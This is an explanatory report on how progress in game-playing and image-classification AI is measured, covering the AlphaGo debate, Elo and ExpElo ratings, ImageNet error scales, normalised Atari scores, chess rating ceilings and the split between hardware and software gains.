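# Measuring progress in game-playing and image-classification AI: benchmarks and subjective assessments

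## Scores, ratings and impressions as measures of AI progress

People can judge how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is improving from scores, such as chess and Go ratings, points in video games, or error rates on a standard set of photographs. They can also ask specialists and the public what systems can do and how quickly they got there. Games and image classification (naming the object in a photograph) have long records of scores and a good deal of published opinion, so the two kinds of evidence can be compared.

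In January 2016 benchmarks and subjective assessments of progress in Go seemed to conflict. Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. On 27 January Google DeepMind, an AI company in London, announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, a professional and the European champion, by five games to none the previous October. No program had beaten a professional without a head start before. Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, called the result a "large, sudden jump in strength"; the Taipei Times (2016) printed "leap" instead of "jump". Miles Brundage quoted Diamond's remark in the opening paragraph of *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, then argued that the advance was less sudden than it looked.

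Diamond (2016), who wrote one of the first Go programs in 1973, traced the strength of such programs back to 1968 in *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*. His account gives good grounds for surprise at AlphaGo's result. In 2013 the best programs still needed a head start of three or four stones to beat a top professional. In October 2015, the month of AlphaGo's match, the leading program Zen lost 3–1 to a German amateur.

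Brundage looked at what had contributed to AlphaGo's result. Other Go programs had improved quickly in the preceding months, after their makers added neural networks (software that learns patterns from examples). AlphaGo ran on far more hardware than anyone had reported using for Go, and DeepMind had put 15 to 20 people on the project. Brundage complained that hardly anybody was modelling trends in Go performance rigorously, so nobody could say whether AlphaGo had departed from the correct trend. He did not claim to have shown that it was on trend.

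Other observers split in the same way. David Fotland, who also wrote a Go program, calls the leap "completely unexpected and unprecedented" in Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. Irpan (2016), a blogger who had studied the search method used in Go programs, found it very impressive but not surprising. DeepMind had circulated a paper in December 2014 on a network that chose good moves without search, and the obvious next step was to combine the two.

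Diamond, Brundage and Irpan disagree little about the facts. Diamond was comparing AlphaGo with the best earlier programs, Brundage with what a large team on a large cluster should have managed, and Irpan with what the research papers had led him to expect. "Sudden" means something different in each comparison. Brundage (2015) had already complained in *Modeling progress in AI* that people who make claims about the pace of AI rarely give enough detail for anyone to evaluate them.

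### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed task with a fixed scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems from different years. The OECD's *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems* defines it more narrowly, as a dataset on which researchers evaluate different techniques. The wider definition is more useful here because a game supplies a task and a way to score it without a dataset.

A benchmark covers only part of the ability that people care about. Eckersley and Nasser's *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* distinguishes between problems, metrics and measurements. A problem is an important category of task, such as recognising images. A metric is one way of measuring progress on a problem, usually with a particular set of test data. A measurement is the score a particular system got on a metric at a particular time. A problem can have several metrics, and a system may do well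 on one and badly on another.

The state of the art is the best score that anyone has published on a benchmark up to a given date, so it never gets worse, even when a newer system does worse than an earlier one. In Eckersley and Nasser's table for CIFAR-10, a test with small pictures in ten categories, one system got 88.79% of the pictures right in June 2012. Another got 84.4% right in July, so the state of the art stayed at 88.79%.

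Many benchmarks began as competitions. According to the OECD chapter, competitions are valuable because outsiders set the test, whereas a system's makers might choose one that suits it. The chapter also notes that organisers typically make the task harder each year. This keeps the contest interesting but makes the scores an unreliable measure of progress, since a lower score in a later year may only mean that the test was harder.

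Games have attracted AI researchers since the field began because their rules are short and complete, a computer can simulate the whole game, and a program can improve by playing against itself. Many people also see skill at chess or Go as a sign of intelligence, although, according to the OECD chapter, board games leave out language and vision and are far more orderly than real life. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, list the games computers had already mastered: noughts and crosses in 1952, draughts in 1994 and chess in 1997. Such a list gives the dates of a few victories, but measuring progress in the years between them requires a rating.

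### How a game rating works

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength. Its definition makes the difference between two players' ratings predict how they will share the points when they meet. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. If A's rating is 100 points higher than its opponent's, the exponent is −0.25, 10 to that power is about 0.56, and A's expected score is 1/1.56, or about 64% of the points. With a 400-point lead, the exponent is −1 and A's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 91%. Each additional 400 points of lead multiplies A's odds by ten.

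After a game, the usual rule adds K × (actual score − expected score) to a player's old rating, where K is a constant that sets how fast ratings change. With K at 20, a player gains about 13 points for beating someone rated 100 points higher and about 7 for beating someone rated 100 points lower. The expected score depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction. A rating is therefore meaningful only within a pool of players who have met each other or have opponents in common.

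The formula also gives the rating difference that a result implies. Fan and AlphaGo played five informal games at a faster pace alongside the formal ones. AlphaGo won these 3–2, a 60% share, which corresponds to a lead of about 70 points. The 5–0 result in the formal match corresponds to no finite lead, because the formula never reaches 100%. That result was good evidence that AlphaGo was the stronger player but poor evidence of the margin, since a program only 100 points stronger than Fan would win all five games about one time in nine, and a program 400 points stronger would do so about six times in ten.

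Playing more games does less to improve a rating estimate when the results are very one-sided. Scientific American reported that AlphaGo had won all but one of 495 games against other programs. If all those opponents had been equally strong, the result would imply a lead of about 1,080 rating points, and a second loss would have cut the lead to about 960. Games against opponents of intermediate strength give a steadier estimate.

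### How an image-classification test works

The usual test for image classification comes from ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her collaborators created it in 2009, and it holds over 14 million images. A yearly ImageNet competition ran from 2010 to 2017 and used 1,000 categories.

Researchers first train a system on photographs, each labelled with one category. They then test it on new photographs with the labels withheld, and the system ranks the categories from most to least likely for each photograph. Top-1 error is the share of test photographs for which the labelled category is not ranked first, and top-5 error is the share for which it is not among the first five.

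A photograph of a golden retriever with a tennis ball between its paws might be labelled "tennis ball". If a system's guesses, in order, are golden retriever, Labrador retriever, tennis ball, cocker spaniel and croquet ball, its answer is wrong under the top-1 rule but correct under the top-5 rule. If the label were "golden retriever", the same answer would be correct under both. Top-5 scoring allows for photographs that show several objects but have a label for only one. It is also more lenient, and a system's top-5 error can never be higher than its top-1 error. Blind guessing among 1,000 categories gives a top-1 error of 99.9% and a top-5 error of 99.5%.

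It matters whether a published figure is top-1 or top-5 error, but authors do not always say. Eckersley and Nasser list the competition winners' results in a column simply headed "Error", from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.3% in 2017. These are top-5 figures, which the competition used to rank entries. Other authors report accuracy, which is 100% minus the error.

An error rate can be measured without other entrants, unlike an Elo rating, but it depends on the labels and cannot fall below zero.

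### Judgements without a scoring rule

A subjective assessment is a judgement of capability or progress that a person makes without a scoring rule. The comments on AlphaGo from January 2016 contain three kinds, which people often conflate: judgements of how capable a system is now, how far the field has come, and when it will reach a milestone.

In the British Go Association's press release *Major Step Forward in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Hajin Lee, a Korean professional who studied the games, judged AlphaGo's ability at the time. She said it "seemed stronger than Fan, but I couldn't tell by how much". The 5–0 result could support little more than that. Toby Manning, who refereed the match, had played the program beforehand and lost by about 17 points. He judged it to be of dan strength, the range of grades for strong players, but was not convinced that it had reached a professional's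 level, and he expected Fan to win.

Further games can test a judgement of this kind within days, but without them it can be rather unstable. In the press release, Lee doubted that AlphaGo was strong enough to play the world's top professionals. In *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, a set of Scientific American interviews from the same date, she gave it an even chance against Lee Sedol, the South Korean who had been the world's leading player for a decade. She explained that she had heard more about the program.

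Diamond's "jump" is a judgement of how far the field has come. Such judgements are harder to check, because checking them requires a record of earlier systems and some agreement on what to count. *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) quotes the AI researcher Bart Selman comparing AlphaGo with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Selman thought AlphaGo was the more significant advance in methods, but he put Deep Blue ahead in absolute performance because it had beaten the best human player and AlphaGo, at that point, had not. He would therefore have had no single answer to which of the two was the greater step forward.

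Forecasts of milestones can eventually be checked, provided the forecaster says which milestone is meant. Manning described a feeling among Go players that programs were about ten years from professional level, while Diamond estimated that beating the top humans would take at least five to ten years. AlphaGo's defeat of the professional Fan Hui settled the first forecast, but the second stayed open until AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

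One person can hold quite different views on the three matters. Jonathan Schaeffer, who designed the draughts program Chinook, told the same interviewers that the gap between AlphaGo and the top humans had "shrunk enormously". He thought the program might close it within a year or two, but he would still have bet on Lee in March. He was wrong about the match, but his views were consistent. A survey with only a question about how impressed he was would have missed most of them.

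### Who has collected the records

For a long time the scores were scattered across papers, tournament tables and hobbyists' websites. Katja Grace gathered some of them for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). For Go she used estimates from Fotland and from a wiki that Go players maintain. In a note on her work, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* repeats Fotland's warning that the early data are poor because programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. The data improve once programs begin to play on KGS, an online Go server. Diamond's use of "sudden" and Brundage's doubts about it both rely on a record with little early data.

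Sarah Constantin's essay *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) compared trends in games, image recognition and other tasks. In the same year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, began the pilot project in which Eckersley and Nasser set out their scheme of problems, metrics and measurements. They typed in some results by hand, imported others from existing collections with a program, and published everything as a notebook that other researchers could add to. They also marked problems by whether most capable humans, only the best humans, or no humans could do them, though they called human performance "a very arbitrary standard, but one we're familiar with".

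The AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University, is broader and includes measures of cost and speed. Its 2019 edition reports that the time needed to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy on rented computers fell from about three hours in October 2017 to 88 seconds in July 2019. However, as the report notes, the last figure is based on top-1 accuracy and the earlier ones on top-5, so the ratio between the first and last figures is not a reliable measure of the speed-up.

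To settle the argument between Diamond and Brundage, one would have to start with the scale, because the same results can look like a steady climb on one scale and a leap on another. The next steps are to examine the record of results, separating better methods from faster machines as far as possible, and then to place human players or labellers on the scale. One can test whether an advance broke the trend only after these steps. Before reading a break in scores as a gain in ability, one also has to check what the scores measure, in photographs and in games. The opinions need comparable treatment, which means collecting them systematically, scoring the forecasts against what happened, and finding out how well people can judge a system by watching it. One can then ask what conclusions the scores and opinions support together.

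## Choosing the scale on which progress is plotted

As long as scores keep improving, progress that slows down on one scale speeds up on some other. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) illustrates this with a chess program whose speed keeps doubling. Each doubling also doubles the number of positions the program examines. The number of moves it looks ahead grows only with the logarithm of its speed, because every extra move multiplies the positions to examine. If each extra move multiplied them by eight, the program would need three doublings to look one move further. Its Elo rating rises by roughly the same amount with each doubling. If the speed doubled every two years, the number of positions examined would grow exponentially over time, while the Elo rating would rise at a roughly constant rate.

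### Two chess ratings that make the same predictions

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, ran into this problem in January 2018. He had published a graph showing that the best chess programs' Elo ratings rose almost linearly for several decades. He took it as a sign that exponential growth in computer speed can produce less than exponential improvement in performance. Some readers objected that a steady rise in Elo is an exponential improvement in quality. Felten answered them in *Singularity Skepticism 3*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

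He granted that one can exponentiate every Elo rating and get a rating that works just as well, which he called ExpElo. If a player's Elo rating is R, let Q = 10^(R/400). Then

expected score of A = Q_A / (Q_A + Q_B)

Dividing the numerator and denominator of the ExpElo formula by Q_A gives the Elo formula, so the two systems predict the same result for every game. Elo uses the difference between two ratings, while ExpElo uses their ratio. Felten estimated that computer chess has historically improved by about 50 Elo points a year, which multiplies the best program's ExpElo rating, Q, by 1.33 each year. Over four decades, that is a gain of 2,000 points in Elo or a factor of 100,000 in ExpElo, and game results can't be used to decide which description is right.

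Felten preferred Elo because people had already chosen it. Arpad Elo proposed the system long before this argument about AI, chess officials adopted it, and the U.S. Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them, so moving up a class means the same degree of superiority at every level. This is a decent reason to call Elo the customary scale for human chess, but a weaker reason to call it the natural measure of skill, since the Federation drew its classes on the Elo scale. The same classes can be expressed on the ExpElo scale, where each starts at 3.2 times the rating at which the class below starts.

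A reader, Sami Liedes, replied that players can only be ranked by strength and that any number attached to them is arbitrary, so its growth rate is no evidence of a general trend. Felten allowed that this was arguably correct for chess. Liedes slightly overstates the point, because game results contain more information than a ranking. If A scores 64% against B and B scores 64% against C, the Elo formula predicts that A will score 76% against C, and games between A and C could prove that wrong. But the results support Elo and ExpElo equally, so Liedes is right that they can't settle whether the growth was linear or exponential.

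### Percentage points and ratios on ImageNet

Felten thought that image recognition avoided the problem because it has a clear natural measure, the share of examples a system gets wrong. The ImageNet record suggests that an error rate still leaves much the same choice of scale. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky and colleagues, 2014) lists the winning top-5 errors up to 2014, and *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reports the winning result for 2015. The last three columns of the table are calculated from these errors.

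| Year | Winning top-5 error | Fall in percentage points | Fall as a share of the previous error | Photographs per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – | 3.5 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% | 3.9 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 36% | 6.1 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 29% | 8.5 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 43% | 14.9 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 47% | 28.0 |

The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell by the most percentage points in 2012, when AlexNet, a deep neural network, won. The drop in 2015 was only a third as large, so progress appears to slow when the error rate itself is plotted. However, 2015 had the largest drop as a share of the errors that remained. The number of photographs the winner classified per error rose by about 2 in 2013, 6 in 2014 and 13 in 2015, which looks like rapid acceleration.

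Authors sometimes give a gain in both absolute and relative terms. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, a paper from early 2015, reports an error of 4.94% against the previous winner's 6.66%, and describes this both as 1.7% better and as a relative improvement of about 26%. Both figures are correct, but they give very different impressions of the advance.

According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the competition's organisers at first used three measures: top-5 error, top-1 error and a hierarchical error that penalised confusing two breeds of dog less than confusing a dog with a container ship. All three ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers kept only top-5 error. The shared ranking was enough to pick a winner, but the measures might still have differed on how far ahead the winner was, or on which year brought the largest advance.

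In a 2017 essay on performance trends, Sarah Constantin plotted the accuracy of the ImageNet winners, saw the curve level off and wrote that progress in image recognition was slowing. After readers objected, she withdrew the claim in a note at the top of the essay. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so gains in percentage points have to shrink as systems approach that limit, however fast they approach it. She then plotted the negative logarithm of the error, a scale on which every halving of the error is an equal step upwards. On that graph, the ImageNet results rose in roughly a straight line from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012.

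Not every benchmark's record forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Constantin drew the same graph for six image benchmarks and found a possible exception in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The best error on MNIST fell from between 0.7% and 0.8% in 1998 to 0.4% within about five years, but took far longer to roughly halve again, reaching 0.21% by the time she wrote. Progress on ImageNet itself seems to have slowed after 2015. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the 2017 winner's error as 2.25%, 37% lower than two years earlier. That is a cut of about 21% a year, compared with 47% in 2015 alone. The yearly gain was also smaller in percentage points and in photographs per error, so the slowdown is harder to attribute to the choice of scale.

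Plotting error on a logarithmic scale has the drawback of magnifying small differences near zero. The test set held 100,000 photographs, so 100 photographs account for a tenth of a percentage point of error. When the error was 28.2%, a difference of 100 photographs changed it by less than half a per cent of its value. At 2.25%, the same difference changes it by more than 4%, so a modest number of doubtful labels could look like a year of slow progress.

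The best scale also depends on what the user wants. Grace argues that translation software gains much more usefulness from a percentage point of accuracy in the 90% range than from one in the 30% range, presumably because people can rely on it without checking every sentence. For someone who pays a fixed price for each wrong label, every percentage point is worth the same. On a million photographs like those in the test, the 2012 advance would have prevented 94,000 mistakes and the 2015 advance about 31,000.

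### One number for many games

Atari scores are also hard to combine. Researchers test programs on dozens of games for the Atari 2600, an old home console, and each game awards points on its own scale. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the usual reference scores. In Pong, random play scores −20.7 and a professional human player scores 14.6. In Private Eye, the figures are 24.9 and 69,571.3. An average of raw scores would mostly reflect the few games with scores in the thousands.

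The standard remedy is the human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

A normalised score sets random play at 0% and the reference human at 100%. A program that does worse than random play gets a negative score, and the scale has no upper limit. In Breakout the random player gets 1.7 points and the human 30.5, so 29 extra points add about 100 percentage points to the normalised score. In Private Eye, 1,000 extra points add 1.4 percentage points. Games in which the human did only slightly better than random play can therefore produce very large normalised scores.

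Researchers then usually report the mean or the median over all games. Here are three invented systems on five invented games, with human-normalised scores in per cent:

| Game | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| 3 | 110 | 80 | 110 |
| 4 | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| 5 | 160 | 2,000 | 160 |
| Mean | 90 | 450 | 110 |
| Median | 110 | 80 | 110 |

If B were A's successor, the mean score would rise fivefold and the median would fall. B is worse than A on two games and far better on one, which almost entirely determines the mean. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the Atari benchmark, includes a real example in which one learning method looks far better on the average score only because of its results in a single game, Zaxxon.

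If C succeeded A, the median would show no progress, although C made large gains on the two hardest games. *The Reactor* (2017) gives the example of Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult game. Typical medians are between 100% and 250% of the human score, so a program that scores nothing in this game does no worse on the median than one that scores 2,500 points, because both scores are below human level and therefore below the median. According to *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022), a system could score zero on nearly half the games without lowering its median. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) warns that developers can easily raise the median by tuning a program for the games near it, while the mean stays poor.

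One compromise is the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, which *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* uses. Another is to cap every score at 100% before averaging. In the invented example this gives A 70%, B 64% and C 90%, which rewards competence across many games but hides any progress beyond the human level. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) recommends the median with a histogram that sorts games into five classes from "failing" to "superhuman". *Hadamax Encoding* (2025) plots the share of games on which a program exceeds each possible score. Such a curve is harder to quote than a single number, but it would show immediately that B's mean is due to game 5.

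Averaging also assumes that 10 percentage points in one game are worth as much as 10 in another. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, borrow an alternative from educational testing called item response theory, which takes the difficulty of each task into account. In its simpler form, the chance that a system with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b is

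1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a expresses how sharply the task separates able systems from weak ones. With a suitable a, this is the Elo formula with a task in place of the opponent. One can even treat the ImageNet test as a single opponent in this way. The winners' odds of a correct answer went from about 2.5 to 1 in 2010 to 27 to 1 in 2015, equivalent to a gain of some 410 Elo points. The method shares Elo's limitation as well: abilities and difficulties are estimates for a particular set of systems and tasks, and they may change when the set does. For Atari it also requires someone to decide what score counts as success.

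### The ceiling on chess ratings

Errors cannot fall below zero, and chess ratings probably have a ceiling too, although nobody can calculate it from the rules. Chess produces many draws, and if a weaker player can occasionally draw against a perfect one, the Elo formula limits the gap between their ratings. For example, if a player rated 2800 could draw one game in fifty, no opponent could have a rating above about 3600 (Regan 2012, *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*).

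Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, also reached this figure by a different route. He had a chess program judge the moves of human players and calculated their average error per move, in units based on the value of a pawn. The average error fell from 0.0883 for players rated 2200 to 0.0572 for players rated 2700. A straight line through the results gives

rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

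so a player who made no errors would have a rating of 3571. The estimate requires extending the line almost 900 points beyond the best players in the data, who themselves covered a range of only 500 points. It also takes the program's judgement as the truth.

Felten used Regan's figure of about 3600 in his 2018 post. He put Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, at about 3400, and AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing itself and had just beaten Stockfish, at perhaps 3500. At 50 points a year, ratings could rise for about two more years, and he expected them to "flatline within a few years".

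The figure of 3600 is uncertain because it depends on which rating list is used. Regan defended it in *Truth From Zero?* (2017) by supposing that a slightly randomised version of the best programs could score 10–15% against any opponent, which puts the ceiling 300 to 380 points above those programs. He started from the ratings of TCEC, a computer-chess championship, which had Stockfish at 3226, and arrived at roughly 3500–3600. CCRL, a group of volunteers who test chess programs, rated Stockfish above 3400, which by the same argument puts the ceiling above 3700.

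Testing Felten's forecast requires a list on which old and new versions of a program play under the same conditions. Computer Chess Index (2026) has ratings for Stockfish versions from 2016 to January 2026, all on one type of processor and at three speeds of play. Stockfish 9 came out on 1 February 2018, just after Felten's post. Since then the average gain in Elo points per year has been as follows:

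| Period | About 8 seconds a game | About 1 minute | About 2½ minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2018 – Sep 2020 | 94 | 77 | 51 |
| Sep 2020 – Jun 2023 | 67 | 42 | 32 |
| Jun 2023 – Jan 2026 | 15 | 8 | 17 |

Felten was right that growth would slow, but he expected it too early. For more than two years after his post, Stockfish improved at least as fast as the historical 50 points a year, and the gains became very small only after mid-2023.

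The index also gives a rough test of the ceiling. If Stockfish 9 had been 200 points short of perfect play in early 2018, no later program could lead it by more than 200 points. Stockfish 18 leads it by 470 points at the fastest speed, 338 at the middle one and 268 at the slowest. The lead shrinks as the programs get more time, so it might drop below 200 in games lasting several hours. Still, a ceiling of 3600 now looks rather low on a scale that had Stockfish at 3400 in 2018.

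Finding a program rated above 3600 would not be a valid test of the ceiling. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on its list for Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, and 3829 on its list for Chess324, another variant. The two lists are separate pools, so the 264-point difference does not measure the program's strength. Banks advises readers to consult other lists.

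Rating lists can disagree about whether a program has improved at all. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022) rates Stockfish 15 and Stockfish 13 equally, at 3574, while Computer Chess Index puts the newer version 59 to 98 points ahead, depending on the speed. Chance may explain part of the difference, since the SSDF rating comes from 480 games, and CCRL gives a margin of about 21 points either way for a program with a similar number of games. The size of a gain also depends on what is counted. Stockfish's developers claim that version 18 gains up to 46 points over version 17 and wins four times as many game pairs as it loses. A lead of 46 rating points corresponds to a score of about 57%. Leaving out the tied pairs and treating the others as single games would give a score of 80%, which corresponds to a lead of 240 points.

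Regan has since become less definite. In his seminar notes, University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), he puts perfect play between 3500 and 4000 and warns that his data are unreliable above about 3100. He now thinks it plausible that the best programs could score at least 25% against any opponent, which would leave less than 200 points to gain. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, puts the limit at about 4000, but his article is largely a conversation with ChatGPT and offers no new measurements.

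### Matching the scale to the question

The scale should depend on the question being asked, and should preferably be chosen before anyone has seen the curve. Any scale will show which system is ahead, since that requires only a ranking. Percentage points are the right unit for measuring how many mistakes a user will encounter. The logarithm of the error is suited to showing whether researchers are still removing the remaining mistakes at the same proportional rate as before. For a collection of games, the share on which a system exceeds a stated level is a better measure of broad competence than the mean score, which a single exceptional result can raise sharply.

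The right scale for studying what causes progress depends on the cause. To predict whether AI that improves itself would accelerate, Grace suggests measuring results in the same way as inputs. If the input is computing power in doublings, for instance, one can measure how many Elo points each doubling adds and whether that gain is falling. Near a performance ceiling, the gain per doubling may fall even if the methods are improving just as quickly, so it helps to repeat the comparison on a harder task or at a faster speed of play, where there is still room to improve.

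## Building a record of scores and separating better methods from faster machines

A record of scores is useful only if it includes the conditions that produced each score. A chess program plays better on a faster processor or with more time to think, so ratings alone can't show whether the program or the computer has improved. Volz and Naujoks (2020), in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards*, ask researchers to describe the game and the abilities it requires, the complexity of their program, and how they collected and averaged the scores. They doubt that famous matches against human champions can provide this evidence. The winning program usually needs so much computing power that extensive testing is impractical, and there is often no second program to compare it with.

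### Chess rating lists

For chess, Grace used rating lists from three groups: the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), CCRL and Chess Engine Grand Tournament (CEGT). The groups play programs against one another under different conditions and calculate Elo ratings from the results.

The SSDF tests programs on standard hardware, at the slow pace of human tournaments, and publishes error margins with its ratings, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. Michael Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) reports that the list covers 155,019 games by 397 computers, an average of about 780 games each. The oldest are 2 MHz machines from 1984. The SSDF replaces its standard machine from time to time, so its record reflects both better programs and faster computers. It changed machines in 2008, just as a much stronger program took the lead.

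CCRL tries to hold the computer constant, so a gap between two programs on one of its lists comes mostly from differences in software. In the years Grace studied, its main list used conditions equivalent to 40 moves in 40 minutes on a 2.4 GHz Athlon processor. It also has a list for fast games, in which each side gets two minutes plus one second a move. The CEGT list in Grace's report is for games played at 40 moves in four minutes.

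Grace rebuilt the history of these lists from archived copies and found changes that could not be real. All the top programs on the CEGT list lost about 200 points at the start of 2012. The previous year's software was still available, so the organisers had presumably changed their method. Graham Banks of CCRL told her that experiments with the rating method had most likely caused some late jumps on its list as well. Apart from a rise in 2008, the best rating on the SSDF list fell as often as it rose between 2007 and 2012. Comparing old and new programs within the same edition of a list avoids some of these errors, because the organisers rated both by the same method.

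Placing programs on the human rating scale requires games against rated people, or an agreed rating for one program from which the others are measured. AI Impacts compares the SSDF list directly with human ratings and dates programs overtaking the best human to 2006, when the program Rybka had 2902 points and Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated human, had 2851. Programs were gaining about 50 points a year, so if the whole list were 100 points too high, that date would be two years too early.

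### Go ranks and stones

Go players measure differences in strength in stones, the extra pieces the weaker player may put on the board before the game starts. Amateur ranks are about one stone apart. They run from around 30 kyu for beginners down to 1 kyu, then up from 1 dan for stronger players. A program that improves by one stone a year needs one stone fewer each year to have an even chance against the same opponent.

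The online server KGS calculates a program's rank from its games against the server's human users. This continuously places programs on the human scale, which a list of games between programs doesn't do. However, KGS doesn't control what hardware programs run on, and programmers tend to use more powerful machines for important tournaments. Many programs entered KGS tournaments without a rank, presumably because they had played too few games. The best single record in Grace's report is for Zen19, a version of the leading program Zen, which gained nearly one dan a year from 2009.

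Most of the figures for earlier decades are the rough estimates that Fotland warned about, but the Ing Cup, a computer Go competition that ran until 2000, provides some actual results. Its winner played strong teenagers, rated about 6 dan on the European scale, for prizes that grew as the program's head start shrank. The smallest head start with which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but stayed the same for three years at another point. It changed only in steps of two stones, so it did not reflect smaller improvements. Grace's rate for Go over three decades combines rough estimates, a few prize matches and server ranks.

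### Competitions and leaderboards for images

The organisers of the yearly ImageNet competition kept the labels of the test photographs secret and scored the entries themselves. Since the competition ended in 2017, researchers have mostly tested their own systems on photographs with public labels and reported the results in papers. Leaderboards collect these results and can add new ones at any time of year, but researchers choose which results to report, and usually nobody repeats the tests.

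Self-reported results also tend to omit information a historian would want. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, collected 124 systems tested on ImageNet and found that most of the papers didn't state the total computation used in training. They had to estimate it from the network's design and the number of training passes, or from the hours of chip time, often assuming that the chips ran at 30% of their maximum speed. They took at most three systems from any paper. They also left out other people's rebuilt versions of earlier systems, because they found the reported performance unreliable.

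A leaderboard needs someone to maintain it. Eckersley and Nasser recorded useful details, such as the two ways researchers start an Atari test game, but nobody has updated their collection since 2017. Papers with Code, a widely used website that listed scores from research papers, lasted until its owner, Meta, closed it in July 2025. Anyone studying a long trend should therefore keep a dated copy of the scores and the papers they came from.

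### Grace's rates of progress

Grace found that chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and Go programs about one stone a year over three decades. She attributed roughly half of the progress in each game to hardware. Across all six fields in her report, the gains from better algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, so hardware accounted for half to two-thirds of the progress.

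Her estimate for chess is uncertain because the evidence conflicts on how much a faster computer contributes. In the 1970s the programmer Ken Thompson played versions of his chess program Belle against each other and found a gain of about 200 points for each extra level of search, at ratings between 1400 and 2000. Searching one level deeper takes about six times the speed, so the gain is about 77 points per doubling of speed. Chess programmers on internet forums put it at 60. The SSDF's new machines of 2008 raised ratings by an average of 120 points. Grace attributed most of this to more processor cores and a 64-bit operating system, which left between 0 and 30 points for the doubling of processor speed.

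If speed doubles every two years, hardware accounts for 39 of the 50 points gained each year by Thompson's figure, 30 by the forum figure, and at most 15 by the SSDF figure. One half is a sensible estimate, but these figures would also support a quarter or three-quarters. For Go, Grace cites experiments in which each doubling of computation added around 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels. In the middle of the range, a program had about a 65% chance of beating a copy of itself with half the computing power.

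### Selection effects

Grace warns that the fields with good records may not be typical. A task on which programs improve quickly attracts attention, and people who compile its history may want to show off the progress. She gives more weight to competitions than to retrospective accounts, and more weight to problems that people singled out before they knew how fast programs would improve.

Her own report illustrates the difference. Programs for Boolean satisfiability, a standard logic problem, improved by 5–15% a year in competitions. The researcher João Marques-Silva collected older results on examples chosen to illustrate rapid progress. The time to solve one of them fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001. Both records may be accurate, but extrapolating from the second would be very misleading about progress on the next problem.

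Chess is fairly safe from this kind of selection because researchers adopted it as a goal long before programs played well. ImageNet is harder to judge because its organisers planned the competition in advance, but much of the later interest followed AlexNet's success in 2012.

The choice of what to measure also introduces bias, because developers can aim at a score, and whatever is easy to measure may improve faster than other qualities. Grace gives the example of speech recognition, where it is easier to test accuracy in particular circumstances than to find out in how many circumstances the software works well, although users care about both. She concludes that scores tend to overestimate the progress we care about. For these reasons she regards many of her figures as optimistic, though a trend that holds across many different tasks is less likely to result from selection.

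### Old and new chess programs on equal terms

Grace estimated the effect of better software by subtracting hardware's contribution from the total. A more direct way is to run old and new programs on the same machine, which isolates the effect of software. The effect of hardware can be measured by running one program at several speeds.

In 2020, Hippke tested a modern chess program at the speeds of old computers. He used Stockfish 8, a version from 2016, and limited the number of positions it could examine. He had it play some 10,000 matches against slower copies of itself and against older programs. At the speed of a 100 MHz desktop computer sold in 1994, its rating fell to about 2850, Kasparov's level. In 1997, IBM still needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov. Hippke concluded that modern software was worth a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power, or about ten years of hardware progress.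 He thought his conversion from old processors to new ones was probably accurate to within 20% and certainly to within 50%, which matters little for a result of this size. He gave the program a gigabyte of memory, which almost no such machine had, but found that memory had only a small effect.

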